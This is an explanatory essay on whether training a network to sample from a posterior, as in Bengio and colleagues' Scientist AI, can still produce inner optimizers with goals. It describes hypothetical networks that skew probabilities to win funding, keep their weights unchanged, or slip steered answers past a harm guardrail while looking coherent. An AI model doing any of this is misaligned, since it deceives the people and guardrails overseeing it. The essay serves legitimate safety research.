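# Whether training a network to sample from a posterior can give it goals

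## How a posterior sampler is trained, and what it would mean for it to have a goal

A neural network gets its abilities from training. Its designers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs some task, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters, often billions of them) until the loss is small. For many current AI systems, part of the task is to earn reward. The system acts or answers, a person or a program rates the result, and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. Researchers in AI safety worry that a capable system trained in this way may come to pursue goals that nobody chose for it. Some of them have proposed training a network instead to weigh competing explanations of a body of data and give each one the probability that the data support, a task that does not require the network to bring anything about.

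It is an open question whether such a network could still end up with goals, because the proposal changes the loss but not the training method. That method is usually gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and more than one kind of computation can produce a low loss.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Each theory has a prior, its probability before anyone looks at the data, and a likelihood, the probability of the data if the theory were true. Multiplying the two gives the theory's score, and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior, the probability distribution over theories after seeing the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an AI that explains the world instead of acting in it, uses a prior that favors short theories.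 The prior halves with each additional bit needed to write a theory down, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one gets more of the posterior.

Suppose there are four competing theories, named 00, 01, 10 and 11. They are equally long, so each has a prior of 1/4. Suppose also that the data had probability 0.1 under theory 00, 0.2 under 01, 0.1 under 10 and 0.4 under 11. Multiplying each probability by the prior, and then by 40 to clear the decimals, gives scores of 1, 2, 1 and 4. The scores add up to 8, which is the normalizing constant, Z. Dividing each score by Z cancels the factor of 40 and gives a posterior of 1/8 for 00, 1/4 for 01, 1/8 for 10 and 1/2 for 11.

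To answer a question with a posterior, one averages over the theories' predictions. If some action is harmful under theories 00 and 01 and harmless otherwise, the average puts the probability of harm at 3/8. Someone who kept only the best theory, 11, would put it at zero. Bengio and colleagues see this difference as a main attraction of the Bayesian approach, because ordinary training can settle on one good explanation and neglect another that is nearly as good and predicts a disaster.

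With four theories, the sum takes a second. With theories of *n* bits, it has 2ⁿ terms, and at 300 bits, the length of a short sentence, it has more terms than there are atoms in the observable universe. The score of one theory may be easy to compute, but its probability also depends on the scores of all its rivals, which are included in the denominator. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet depends on snow, sleet, the sprinkler and everything else that might have wetted the lawn.

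One older remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which steps from theory to theory by small random changes and accepts or rejects each step so that, over time, it visits each theory in proportion to its score. It needs only ratios of scores, so it never computes Z. But it starts afresh for every new question, and it can stay around one cluster of good theories for a very long time before it crosses to another. Amortized inference instead trains a single network in advance to answer many inference questions, so each later question takes little more computation than a pass through the network. The answers are approximate, and their accuracy depends on how well the training went.

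### Generative flow networks and the trajectory balance loss

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is one kind of network for amortized sampling. It builds an object step by step, such as a molecule from fragments or a theory from bits, and draws each step at random from probabilities that it computes. Training aims to make the network produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given positive score. This is useful to chemists, who can use the estimated strength with which a molecule binds to a protein as the score and get many different good candidates instead of copies of one. In the GFlowNet literature, the score is called a "reward", which can mislead because the network does not learn to maximize it.

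*Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) explains the "flow" as water in pipes. Water enters at the empty object and runs through the partial objects, dividing wherever there is a choice, without leaking. The flow is correct when the amount that reaches each finished object equals that object's score. In the four-theory example, eight units enter. Five must go to the names that begin with 1, and three to those that begin with 0. Of the five, four go to 11 and one to 10. Of the three, two go to 01 and one to 00. The exact sampler chooses bits in the same proportions. It writes 1 as the first bit with probability 5/8 and then 1 as the second bit with probability 4/5, so it produces 11 half the time.

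Describing a flow requires two sets of probabilities and a total, Z. The forward policy gives the probability of each next step from a partial object. The backward policy gives, for any object, the probability that it came from each of its possible predecessors. The network has to learn Z because nobody can compute it for a problem of realistic size. If the network writes its objects in a fixed order, as in the example, each partial name has exactly one predecessor, so all the backward probabilities equal 1 and drop out of the calculation.

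Trajectory balance is a loss on one complete construction path, from the empty object to a finished one:

loss = ( log [ Z × product of forward probabilities / (score × product of backward probabilities) ] )²

The numerator is the flow that the network currently sends along the path, and the denominator is the flow that the score requires there. If they are equal, their ratio is 1, so its logarithm and the loss are both 0. Because the loss is the square of this logarithm, twice the required flow gives the same loss as half of it.

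If an untrained network picks each bit by a fair coin flip and its estimate of Z is already right, it sends 8 × 1/4 = 2 units down every path.

| Theory | Score (flow required) | Exact probability | Probability under the uniform policy | Flow under the uniform policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 01 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.48 |
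| 11 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.48 |

In each training step, the program draws a path from the forward policy, or from a flattened version of it that explores more widely. It computes the loss on that path and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. When the path ends in 11, the flow is too small, and the update makes 11 more probable. After 00 or 10, the update makes the theory just drawn less probable. After 01, nothing changes because the loss is already zero. The update also raises the estimate of Z after 11 and lowers it after 00 or 10. Whitammer and colleagues found it helpful to let Z learn faster than the rest. The training program needs only a way to score the theories the network writes, so no one has to supply correct samples.

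Earlier GFlowNet losses compared inflow with outflow at single partial objects, or across single steps. According to *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), such losses take many updates to carry a mismatch at the finished object back to the first choices, and longer paths take more updates. Trajectory balance puts the whole path into one ratio, so the first bit is corrected in the same update as the last.

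In the example, zero loss means exact sampling. If the loss is zero on every path, then Z × P(x) equals the score of x for each of the four theories. The probabilities sum to 1 and the scores sum to 8, so adding the four equations gives Z = 8, and each theory's probability is its score divided by 8. Whitammer and colleagues prove the general result. The posterior is thus the sampling target, the distribution that the network would reproduce exactly if its loss were zero on every path.

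Zero loss everywhere is a strong condition. A network that always writes 01 and has settled on Z = 2 sends two units along the only path it takes. The score there is also 2, so the network records zero loss even though it misses three quarters of the posterior. The theorem therefore requires that training have some chance of visiting every path. A real run can meet this condition only in a formal sense, because the space is too large to visit in full.

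Even a network that samples exactly from the posterior can build its samples in more than one way. Suppose it may write the two bits in either order. Theory 11 then has two predecessors, one with only its left bit written and one with only its right bit, and the backward policy determines how the four units of flow into 11 are divided between the two routes. If all the flow to every theory takes the left-first route, the result is the earlier solution. If each theory's flow is divided evenly, the network first writes a 1 on the left with probability 5/16, a 0 on the left with 3/16, a 1 on the right with 3/8 and a 0 on the right with 1/8. Both networks have zero loss and produce 11 half the time. Designers can remove this freedom by fixing the backward policy in advance. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) restates an earlier result that trajectory balance then has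 a single global minimum.

A network trained to maximize its score would write 11 every time, for an average score of 4, while the exact sampler averages 2.75. However, Whitammer and colleagues note that when each object has only one construction path, GFlowNet training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping the output varied. Suppose the reward in the example is the average logarithm of the score plus the entropy of the network's samples. Always writing 11 gets log 4 + 0 = 1.39. The exact sampler gets 0.87 + 1.21 = 2.08, which is log 8, the highest reward any policy can get. So a posterior sampler also maximizes something, and the absence of the word "reward" from its description proves little about what it will do. What the score depends on matters more. Here it depends on the theory and a fixed body of data, and not on anything that happens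 after someone reads the theory.

### The training algorithm and the trained network

All of this describes training, in which gradient descent changes the weights. An account of goals has to distinguish training from running the finished network, which computes an output from an input with its weights fixed. No loss is computed during a run, so if the network has goals then, they must lie in the algorithm that its weights implement.

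Very different algorithms can implement the exact sampler for the four theories. One network might store three probabilities: 5/8 for the first bit, 4/5 for a second 1 after a 1, and 2/3 for a second 1 after a 0. Another might store the four scores and calculate each probability by adding up the scores of the theories still within reach and dividing. A network with too many theories to add up might search for the few with high scores, which dominate the sum, and estimate the rest. We can at least describe a fourth network that represents the people who will read its output, has some use for their trust, and gives exact probabilities because exactness keeps that trust. In the small example, all four networks output the same probabilities, and the trajectory balance loss is zero for each.

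*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard vocabulary for this difference. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that rank high by an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through weights. A trained network may or may not fit it. One that does is called an inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses to rank its options is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever ranking happened to give good results in training, not something a programmer wrote down, and it can differ from the loss.

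On this definition, good results are not evidence that a system is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no search itself, because its designer did the searching. In their view, most image classifiers don't run a search either. TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent, does, because its designers built into the network a search through a tree of imagined future states. An inner optimizer is the network itself, when the algorithm it runs is a search, rather than a smaller agent hidden among the weights.

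A system can fit the definition without having any goal for the world, as a program that searches for proofs of a theorem does, and this gap matters for posterior samplers. Hubinger and colleagues are worried about systems that push the world in some coherent and unsafe direction, and they assume that a system that searches has enough structure to do so. In a footnote they concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

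### Three senses of "goal-directed"

People who say that a trained sampler might have goal-directed internals may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

They may mean a search for high-scoring objects. The network generates candidate theories internally, compares their scores and concentrates on the promising ones before it outputs a bit. This makes it an inner optimizer in the sense just given, with the score, or some stand-in for it, as the mesa-objective. The network ranks theories, and it need not represent who will read them to do so. Searching for the best theory also does not imply reporting it, since a sampler that has found 11 must still write something else half the time.

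They may instead mean a preference about the network's own loss or weights. Such a network would choose its outputs for their effect on the recorded loss or the next update. The collapsed policy that always writes 01 shows how this could differ from a preference for accuracy. The policy does not track the posterior, but its recorded loss is zero, so it produces no update. It could therefore satisfy a network that preferred low recorded losses, or one that preferred to keep its weights as they are. To have either preference, the network would need some representation of its own training. The toy sampler has nowhere to get one, because its only input is the bits written so far. A network trained on a large library of text might get one, because the text includes descriptions of how people train networks.

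Lastly, they may mean a world-directed goal, which is a disposition to choose outputs for their effects on the outside world. Suppose a laboratory will spend its budget on whichever theory the sampler favours, and the sampler gives 11 a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5 to make its funding more certain. If the sampler scales the other three probabilities down in proportion and leaves Z at 8, the loss is about 0.03 on the path to 11 and 0.05 on each of the others. The same error made for any other reason would produce the same losses. The difference appears only when one varies what readers would do with the answer and keeps the data the same, because a sampler with the goal would then change its probabilities.

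A preference for accurate predictions can become a goal about the world if it extends far enough into the future. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. An AI that only preferred a low loss on a fixed dataset would have no reason to do this, though it could still have a reason to control the computer that records the loss. Whether a preference is limited to the training program depends on how the network represents what it prefers, which the formula for the loss does not specify.

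Researchers do not always draw these distinctions in the same way. Bengio and colleagues call an agent goal-directed if it breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the ordinary way, by maximizing the probability of the observed labels, does not qualify, but they write that it acquires a preference if its designers give one class double weight. The weighted classifier need not run a search, so Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimizer. It also has no world-directed goal, because it does not choose its labels for their effects. The theorem prover, by contrast, is an optimizer with no preference about its environment. Two people using different definitions of "goal-directed" could therefore disagree about whether a sampler is goal-directed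 even if they agreed on every fact about its weights.

The question is what gradient descent produces when it trains a large network to sample from a posterior. It might produce a search for good theories, a preference about the training process, a world-directed goal, or a mass of learned shortcuts that is none of these. The world-directed goal is the main one that would make a sampler dangerous in itself. The search matters mainly because it might lead to such a goal, and much of the dispute is about whether it can.

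The answer matters most for the Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that the AI-safety organisation LawZero is developing. It is meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to do harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The 2025 design has two parts, a world model that generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories. It names GFlowNet losses among the ways to train both, though by then researchers had tried such methods only on narrow domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version built around a single network, the Predictor,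 which reports approximate posterior probabilities of statements in ordinary language. The training loss need not be trajectory balance, as long as its only minimum is the posterior. The Predictor can answer at once, or it can average over intermediate statements proposed by a companion network, the Explainer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that the two routes should agree in a well-trained Predictor, just as the 3/8 probability of harm in the example is the same whether one recalls it or adds it up from the theories. *Safety from Honesty* offers a safety argument for the design and answers several objections, including that an inner optimizer might emerge in training and generalize toward goals that the loss never rewarded. This objection is serious for a guardrail, because the network estimating the risks of actions would then have a stake in which ones go ahead.

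## The case that posterior training gives a network no goals of its own

The designers of the Scientist AI believe that a network can forecast the world in detail, including what people and other AIs will do, without preferring any outcome. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares such a network to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple down just as hard whoever is under the tree, and someone who knew the laws could predict where the apple would land without wanting it to land anywhere in particular. In 2025, the designers argued that the posterior is similarly free of preferences, and that a network that matched it exactly would have no room for goals. In 2026, they tried to extend the argument to the imperfect networks that training produces.

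### Three pillars of agency

In their 2025 argument, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three pillars: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but paralysed, has none, however intelligent that person is. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to learn and reason. Each comes in degrees. They claim that an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Their design keeps the intelligence and reduces the other two. The network can only output probabilities, and its training should give it no goals.

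Limiting the network's affordances protects less than it seems to, because people act on the probabilities it outputs. A guardrail's estimate determines whether another AI's action goes ahead, and a published forecast can affect a market or an election. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is why a question-answering system with goals for the world would be worrying. The argument for safety therefore depends mostly on the claim that the network has no goals.

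They support that claim by arguing that any goal involves an arbitrary choice between an outcome and some alternative, such as its opposite, which no evidence could have settled. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's reward, the same training method produces a program that tries to lose. Log likelihood, the usual loss for a predictor, has no such switch. Suppose an event happens 30% of the time and a network gives it probability *q*. The average loss is

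−0.3 log *q* − 0.7 log(1 − *q*)

The expected loss is lowest at *q* = 0.3, whether the event is a cure or a catastrophe. Counting every occurrence twice, as in the double-weighted classifier, raises the event's weight in the loss from 0.3 to 0.6 and moves the minimum to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46, though the data do not justify the change.

A loss whose minimum is the posterior resembles the unweighted loss. The prior and the data determine every probability, so there is no other term that someone could use to favour one outcome. Someone must still choose the prior, but that means choosing how much to believe each theory before seeing the evidence, and a bias toward short theories does not obviously favour any particular future.

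This argument is about the loss, so it applies to the network only as far as the network matches the loss's minimum. Bengio and colleagues also describe a case in which a harmless loss leads to goal-directed behaviour. On their definition, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. But people write in pursuit of goals, so if someone puts a goal in the prompt, the model continues as a person with that goal probably would, and a little software can turn those continuations into actions. The designers therefore need to control what the network learns to predict as well as how they score it.

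### Closing off the routes to a goal

The 2025 design adds four restrictions, each of which closes off one way for a goal to enter or to have an effect.

The training objective does not depend on what the network does to the world. An agent in reinforcement learning can raise its reward by changing its surroundings, but training the Scientist AI changes only the network's parameters, while the data and the prior stay fixed. The sampler that inflated the probability of theory 11 to secure its funding would gain nothing in training from the money, because funding does not enter the loss.

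One possible objection is that agents trained in computer games learn to pursue goals inside them, even though a game is also sealed off from the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that their network receives no explicit reward, maintains many hypotheses instead of settling on one policy, and answers all kinds of questions, not only those about how to reach a goal. They make an exception for requests for plans, because sampling the most probable successful plans may resemble reward maximization closely enough to bring back its dangers.

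Another restriction is that every query must have exactly one correct answer. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden process in the network could choose among them by their effects and pay no price in loss. Bayes' rule usually prevents this, but it fails when the question assumes something impossible. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. A correct answer *a* therefore satisfies

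*a* × P(X) = P(X and Y)

If P(X) is zero, P(X and Y) is also zero, so the equation becomes *a* × 0 = 0, which every number satisfies. In the four-theory example, someone might ask how likely the action is to be harmful if the true theory's first bit is both 0 and 1. The loss could not penalize any answer. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They would have the guardrail reject questions whose premises are contradictory or very improbable. Very improbable premises magnify small errors. If P(X) is one in a billion, an error of one in ten billion in P(X and Y) changes the answer by 0.1.

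When a forecast influences the event it predicts, more than one forecast can also be accurate. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, because depositors stay calm, and a 90% chance if the forecast is 90%, because they rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate if published. Even a system that selected forecasts only for accuracy would therefore strongly affect the bank's chance of surviving by giving one rather than the other.

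The design's remedy is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the computer deletes the answer before anyone reads it. That question has one correct answer, which has no influence in the scenario it describes. But the forecast may be wrong about a world in which people do read it. The scenario must also be consistent with what the network has learned, or the problem of impossible premises returns. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing the answer would do harm, without changing the answer.

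The last restriction is that the network keeps no memory between queries. The same query therefore always gets the same answer, and the network can't use what it worked out for one user when it answers the next. The authors argue that an agent needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal and its situation. A hidden agent might still infer its situation from clues in the question, so they advise either not mentioning the AI in the question or stipulating that it has no contact with the world.

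Statelessness makes it harder for a network to carry out a plan over many conversations, but it does not rule out a goal. Every query uses the same weights, so a preference that training had built into them would be present each time. The network could then bias its answers to thousands of separate questions in the same direction without any memory of earlier answers.

The argument from uniqueness applies in full only to a network with zero loss. Bengio and colleagues write that at the global optimum, the network can give only the correct answer, so it cannot substitute one that would influence the world. They concede that in practice, training only approximates this optimum. They compare the search for good theories to mapping every mountain on Earth with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The explorer may miss a whole range, as the collapsed sampler missed three of the four theories, or may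 find a range and map it badly.

Part of their answer is to use more computation. The world model can generate as many training examples as the available computation allows, so a shortage of data does not stop the network from getting closer to the correct probabilities. In the meantime, they would estimate the network's error and make the guardrail stricter to allow for it. This helps if the errors are more or less haphazard, but an estimate of their average size would be less reassuring if they served some purpose. The 2025 argument includes little about what determines which kind of error remains.

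### Implicit agency and contextualized data

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may not be able to detect in what a system says. They trace it to the current practice of training models first to imitate people, who have goals, and then to produce answers that people rate highly. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the second step as training a model to please, which in effect trains it to care about the consequences of its own outputs. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid the first step by changing the data and the second by changing the training signal.

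The change to the data, called contextualization, marks every training record as one of two kinds. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Almost all ordinary text is a communication act. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record contains only the fact that the society said so. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a separate, unobserved variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from everything else it has learned.

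Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on them would become more likely to make the claim, while a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people making it. The same applies to goals. If a character in a novel says that no one must ever switch her off, training makes an ordinary model better at continuing in her voice, while the Predictor uses the line as evidence about what such characters say.

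For this to work, the Predictor must learn to distinguish "X is true" from "someone wrote X", even on subjects where it has seen almost no records of the factual kind. The design therefore constrains the Explainer, the companion network that proposes intermediate statements. Whenever a record reports that someone asserted X, the Explainer must include the truth of X among the possible causes. The Predictor then has to assign X a probability, which training adjusts according to how well X helps explain the record. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor facts as explanations because one fact can account for many records. If a compound has some property, that fact explains reports by many chemists in many languages, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

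The paper labels this expectation an assumption and suggests testing it by asking about the same claim in both forms and checking that the answers cohere. It sets out what contextualization must achieve but does not provide a finished method. Contextualization does not reduce the Predictor's knowledge of human motives. The paper argues that one could still recover an ordinary language model's predictions from the Predictor, so it must be able to work out what a person with a given goal would write. But a factual question is no longer a request for such a prediction.

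### Consequence invariance

The training signal must satisfy consequence invariance. Informally, this means that the loss, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network may not reward or penalize a Predictor for what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best, since a version could do well by making events easier to forecast.

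The rule still lets the Predictor learn about consequences. It allows training to penalize the Predictor when its probability of a flood, or of a harm caused by its own answer, differs from the posterior's, but not for causing the flood. If people later observe what an answer caused, they may add the observation to the data for a future training run, but not for the current one.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, using symmetry. For example, if a fair coin will be tossed next year, swapping heads and tails in every possible future leaves the past unchanged and turns each possible world into another with the same prior probability. The definition covers all reshufflings that preserve the past and the prior in this way. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it always gives the same answer to a question and to its reshuffled version, so it must give heads and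 tails the same probability. A loss is consequence-invariant if reshuffling a Predictor never changes its loss, so a Predictor that leans toward heads by 0.1 must have the same loss as one that leans toward tails by 0.1. A training process is consequence-invariant if reshuffling the Predictor before an update has the same effect as reshuffling it afterwards.

They prove that the posterior has this property, and the proof is short. Write D for the data. The posterior probability of *y* given *x* is a ratio of two prior probabilities:

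P₀(*x* and *y* and D) / P₀(*x* and D)

A reshuffling leaves D unchanged because the data lie in the past, and by definition it leaves the prior probability of every event unchanged. The numerator and denominator of the ratio therefore stay the same. A randomly initialized network will almost certainly lack the property because its errors are lopsided, so the requirement applies to the training process and not to every network produced during training.

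One of the paper's examples shows how the symmetry can prevent a Predictor from steering toward a goal. A marker moves along a number line, one step at a time, and the forecast probability of a step up becomes the actual probability, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct once made. A Predictor with the goal of moving the marker to +10 could forecast 3/4 whenever the marker was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above, without making an inaccurate forecast. But an invariant Predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images. If it favors a step up at −5, it must favor a step down by the same amount at +5. Steering toward +10 requires favoring a step up at both points, so no invariant Predictor can do it.

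An invariant Predictor could still steer the marker toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The paper notes this and shows that invariance prevents such steering if the line is replaced by a ring and the marker starts at a random position, since no position is then special. In general, the protection depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether the Predictor's language can express them, which the paper does not analyse. If the past already determines a future event, no reshuffling changes that event, and the definition does not constrain how the Predictor predicts it.

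The link between the informal rule and the formal one is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that a loss which rewarded Predictors for causing preferred outcomes would break the symmetry. They admit that the formal requirement is strong and hard to certify from a network's behaviour. In one possible design, one part of the loss fits explanations to past data, and the other trains predictions about the future from those explanations, with its gradients blocked from changing the explanations. They have not yet analysed whether this is enough to satisfy the formal definition.

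The 2026 design also handles self-fulfilling forecasts differently. It trains the network to estimate how probable an event would be if the system were to output a given number, rather than if nobody saw the answer. In the bank example, the Predictor would give 5% if the output were 5% and 90% if it were 90%. Each question has one correct answer, so the Predictor doesn't choose between forecasts. The scaffold, which is the ordinary program code around the network, chooses which forecast to publish. It must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less expected harm. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making sure the network evaluates such hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

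### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path between two safe points. It starts with random weights, which are very unlikely to contain a persistent goal, because pursuing one in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices. It moves toward the posterior, which has no goals either. The danger lies in the networks between these points, where a real training run always stops, and the main theorem of the 2026 paper is about those networks.

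The theorem concerns a harmful event H that the designers specify, such as the AI copying itself to an outside server. The Predictor runs behind a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the Predictor itself estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount. (The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.) A Predictor that systematically underestimated harm could get past this check. A Predictor therefore counts as dangerous if deploying it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a threshold, compared with a system that never answers. For example, if H has a probability of 1% when the system never answers and 2% when it is deployed, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, and the Predictor is dangerous if the threshold is 0.5.

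This definition limits what the theorem can show in two ways. First, the probabilities come from the posterior, not from the true state of the world, so a hazard with no evidence in the data does not count. Second, whether a network is dangerous depends on whether its behaviour makes H more likely. Errors can happen to do that in a network with no goals, and a world-directed goal may never do it. A small bound would therefore show that a certain kind of harmful behaviour is improbable, but not that the network has no goals.

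The theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that each band contains networks that are about equally far from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

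If at most one network in a million is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability that the trained network is dangerous is at most one in a thousand. Whichever band the trained network falls into, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is also at most C × R.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is only algebra once one grants that C exists. The proof requires that C be finite and that training cannot reach a set of Predictors that random weights had no chance of producing. It does not use consequence invariance. A training process that rewarded harm would also satisfy the theorem, but C might then be a million, and the theorem would show only that the probability is at most 1. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because of invariance. They argue that no training signal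 points towards the dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident, if danger happened to go along with something that training does favour, such as coherence. They expect R to be small because H would require many coordinated errors.

| Step in the 2026 argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| The posterior is the only Predictor with zero loss | Requirement on the design of the loss |
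| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| A loss that rewards outcomes is not consequence-invariant | Informal argument |
| The training process is consequence-invariant | Requirement, hard to certify |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every band at the start (R is small) | Informal argument |
| Training multiplies their share by a limited factor (C is finite) | Assumption |
| That factor is small | Informal argument |
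| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proof, given that C is finite |
| The exact posterior, behind the guardrail, is safe | Assumption |

The assumption in the last row is necessary because the guardrail checks answers one at a time, and many answers that are each acceptable could add up to an unacceptable risk. If the assumption is false, the exact posterior counts as dangerous, and better training would bring the network closer to it. The theorem also requires that the prior and the data be neutral, meaning that nobody chose them to produce a particular effect, and that training include enough questions about safety for errors on them to show up in the loss. The theorem does not cover misuse by people, agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor, or groups of interacting Predictors.

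For readers who doubt that C is small, the paper offers a simpler result that uses neither C nor R. If the network's answers converge to the posterior as training continues, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. But this result assumes convergence and gives no guarantee about a network whose training stopped early, which was the gap the authors conceded in 2025.

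Bengio and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer the objection that an inner optimizer might emerge, which they do not claim is impossible. They argue that the bound holds whatever causes the errors, because an inner optimizer would need the same coordinated pattern of underestimates to bring about H as an unlucky network would. The Explainer adds another obstacle. If the Predictor reasons through statements in ordinary language, a scheme must either appear in those statements, where people can read it, or make the statements' probabilities inconsistent, which raises the loss.

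They accept that this does not fully settle the matter. A network may have internal representations that it never expresses in language, and they are still concerned about an inner optimizer that gives coherent explanations in general while steering the answers that matter for safety. They expect such networks to be rare, and training does not reward producing them. But gradient descent could still favour networks with internal goals for some other reason, for instance because a network that searches is better at the task.

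## The case that training can still produce an inner optimizer

Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, so if a network that searches predicts better than one that doesn't, gradient descent tends to keep the search. Hubinger and colleagues built their 2019 account of inner optimizers on this observation. Training scores a network's outputs, not how it computed them, whether the score is a squared logarithm or a reward. Most of their examples come from reinforcement learning, but they write that an inner optimizer could in principle appear in any sufficiently expressive learned system.

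If Hubinger and colleagues are right, training a posterior sampler without a reward does not prevent it from becoming an inner optimizer. The chance that it becomes one depends on the task and the training process, and their 2019 paper lists features of both that would raise or lower that chance. The list is based on theory, and they call their work speculative. They doubted that experiments on the systems of the time could settle much, partly because nobody had a precise definition of an optimizer to test against.

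### When a sampler gains from searching

Finding a good answer takes a certain amount of work, which Hubinger and colleagues measure in bits, one for each time a search halves the set of remaining options. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network's habits, or the network can do it at run time for the case in front of it. Suppose that training has P bits of work to spend and that the task contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy. Building a network that can do *x* bits of searching costs f(*x*), and training spreads what is left evenly over the situations. Each situation then gets

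(P − f(*x*)) / N + *x*

bits in total. Let P be 1,000, and let each bit of run-time search cost 50 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation, a network of pure habit gets 100 bits for each, while a network that puts everything into search gets only 20. With 100 kinds, habit supplies 10 bits and search still supplies 20. Search becomes the better investment at 50.

Diversity therefore favors an inner optimizer, and the Scientist AI has a very diverse task. Its designers want it to answer almost any question that can be phrased as a statement in ordinary language, including questions about situations that are rare in the data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping AI systems to narrow tasks to make inner optimizers less likely, and a general question-answerer lacks that protection. However, their formula assumes that every situation needs a completely different strategy. Questions to the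 Predictor overlap a lot, since the same piece of chemistry helps answer thousands of them. The effective N is therefore smaller than the number of possible questions, but nobody knows by how much.

Pressure to compress could also produce an inner optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network to get through one long maze. A list of all the turns takes many bits to store, while a general method for finding paths takes few, so a training process with a strong bias toward short programs might produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues made a similar comparison to argue that a world model is much simpler than the inference machine that answers questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well by intuition takes a large neural network. This also suggests that a network could save a lot of space by storing the world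 model and searching it when a question arrives.

This pressure comes from the network's limited size and from the tendency of trained networks to fit simple functions. The prior over theories does not add to it, because it penalizes long theories, not complicated networks. The designers plan to use the largest network they can, which would leave more room for stored habits. But Hubinger and colleagues expect large networks to be more prone to inner optimization, since they can implement a wider range of algorithms.

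The data also make an inner optimizer more likely, because most of the Predictor's records report what people said, and people plan. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a network that can reason about other optimizers probably has machinery it could reuse to optimize, and predicting a person's choices might require a process much like human judgment, including motives. Contextualization keeps the network from answering factual questions in a character's voice, but the network still has to infer why the character spoke.

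Limits on computation make an inner optimizer less likely, and so does amortization, which moves work from run time into training. Hubinger and colleagues think that moving work into training generally favors a network of tuned heuristics, and they conjecture that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never an optimizer. Bengio and colleagues describe a related effect on theories. The equations of quantum physics are accurate but take too much computation to apply to a large molecule, so a system with limited computation will come to rely on the approximations of chemistry. A network under the same limits might likewise learn shortcuts instead of a search.

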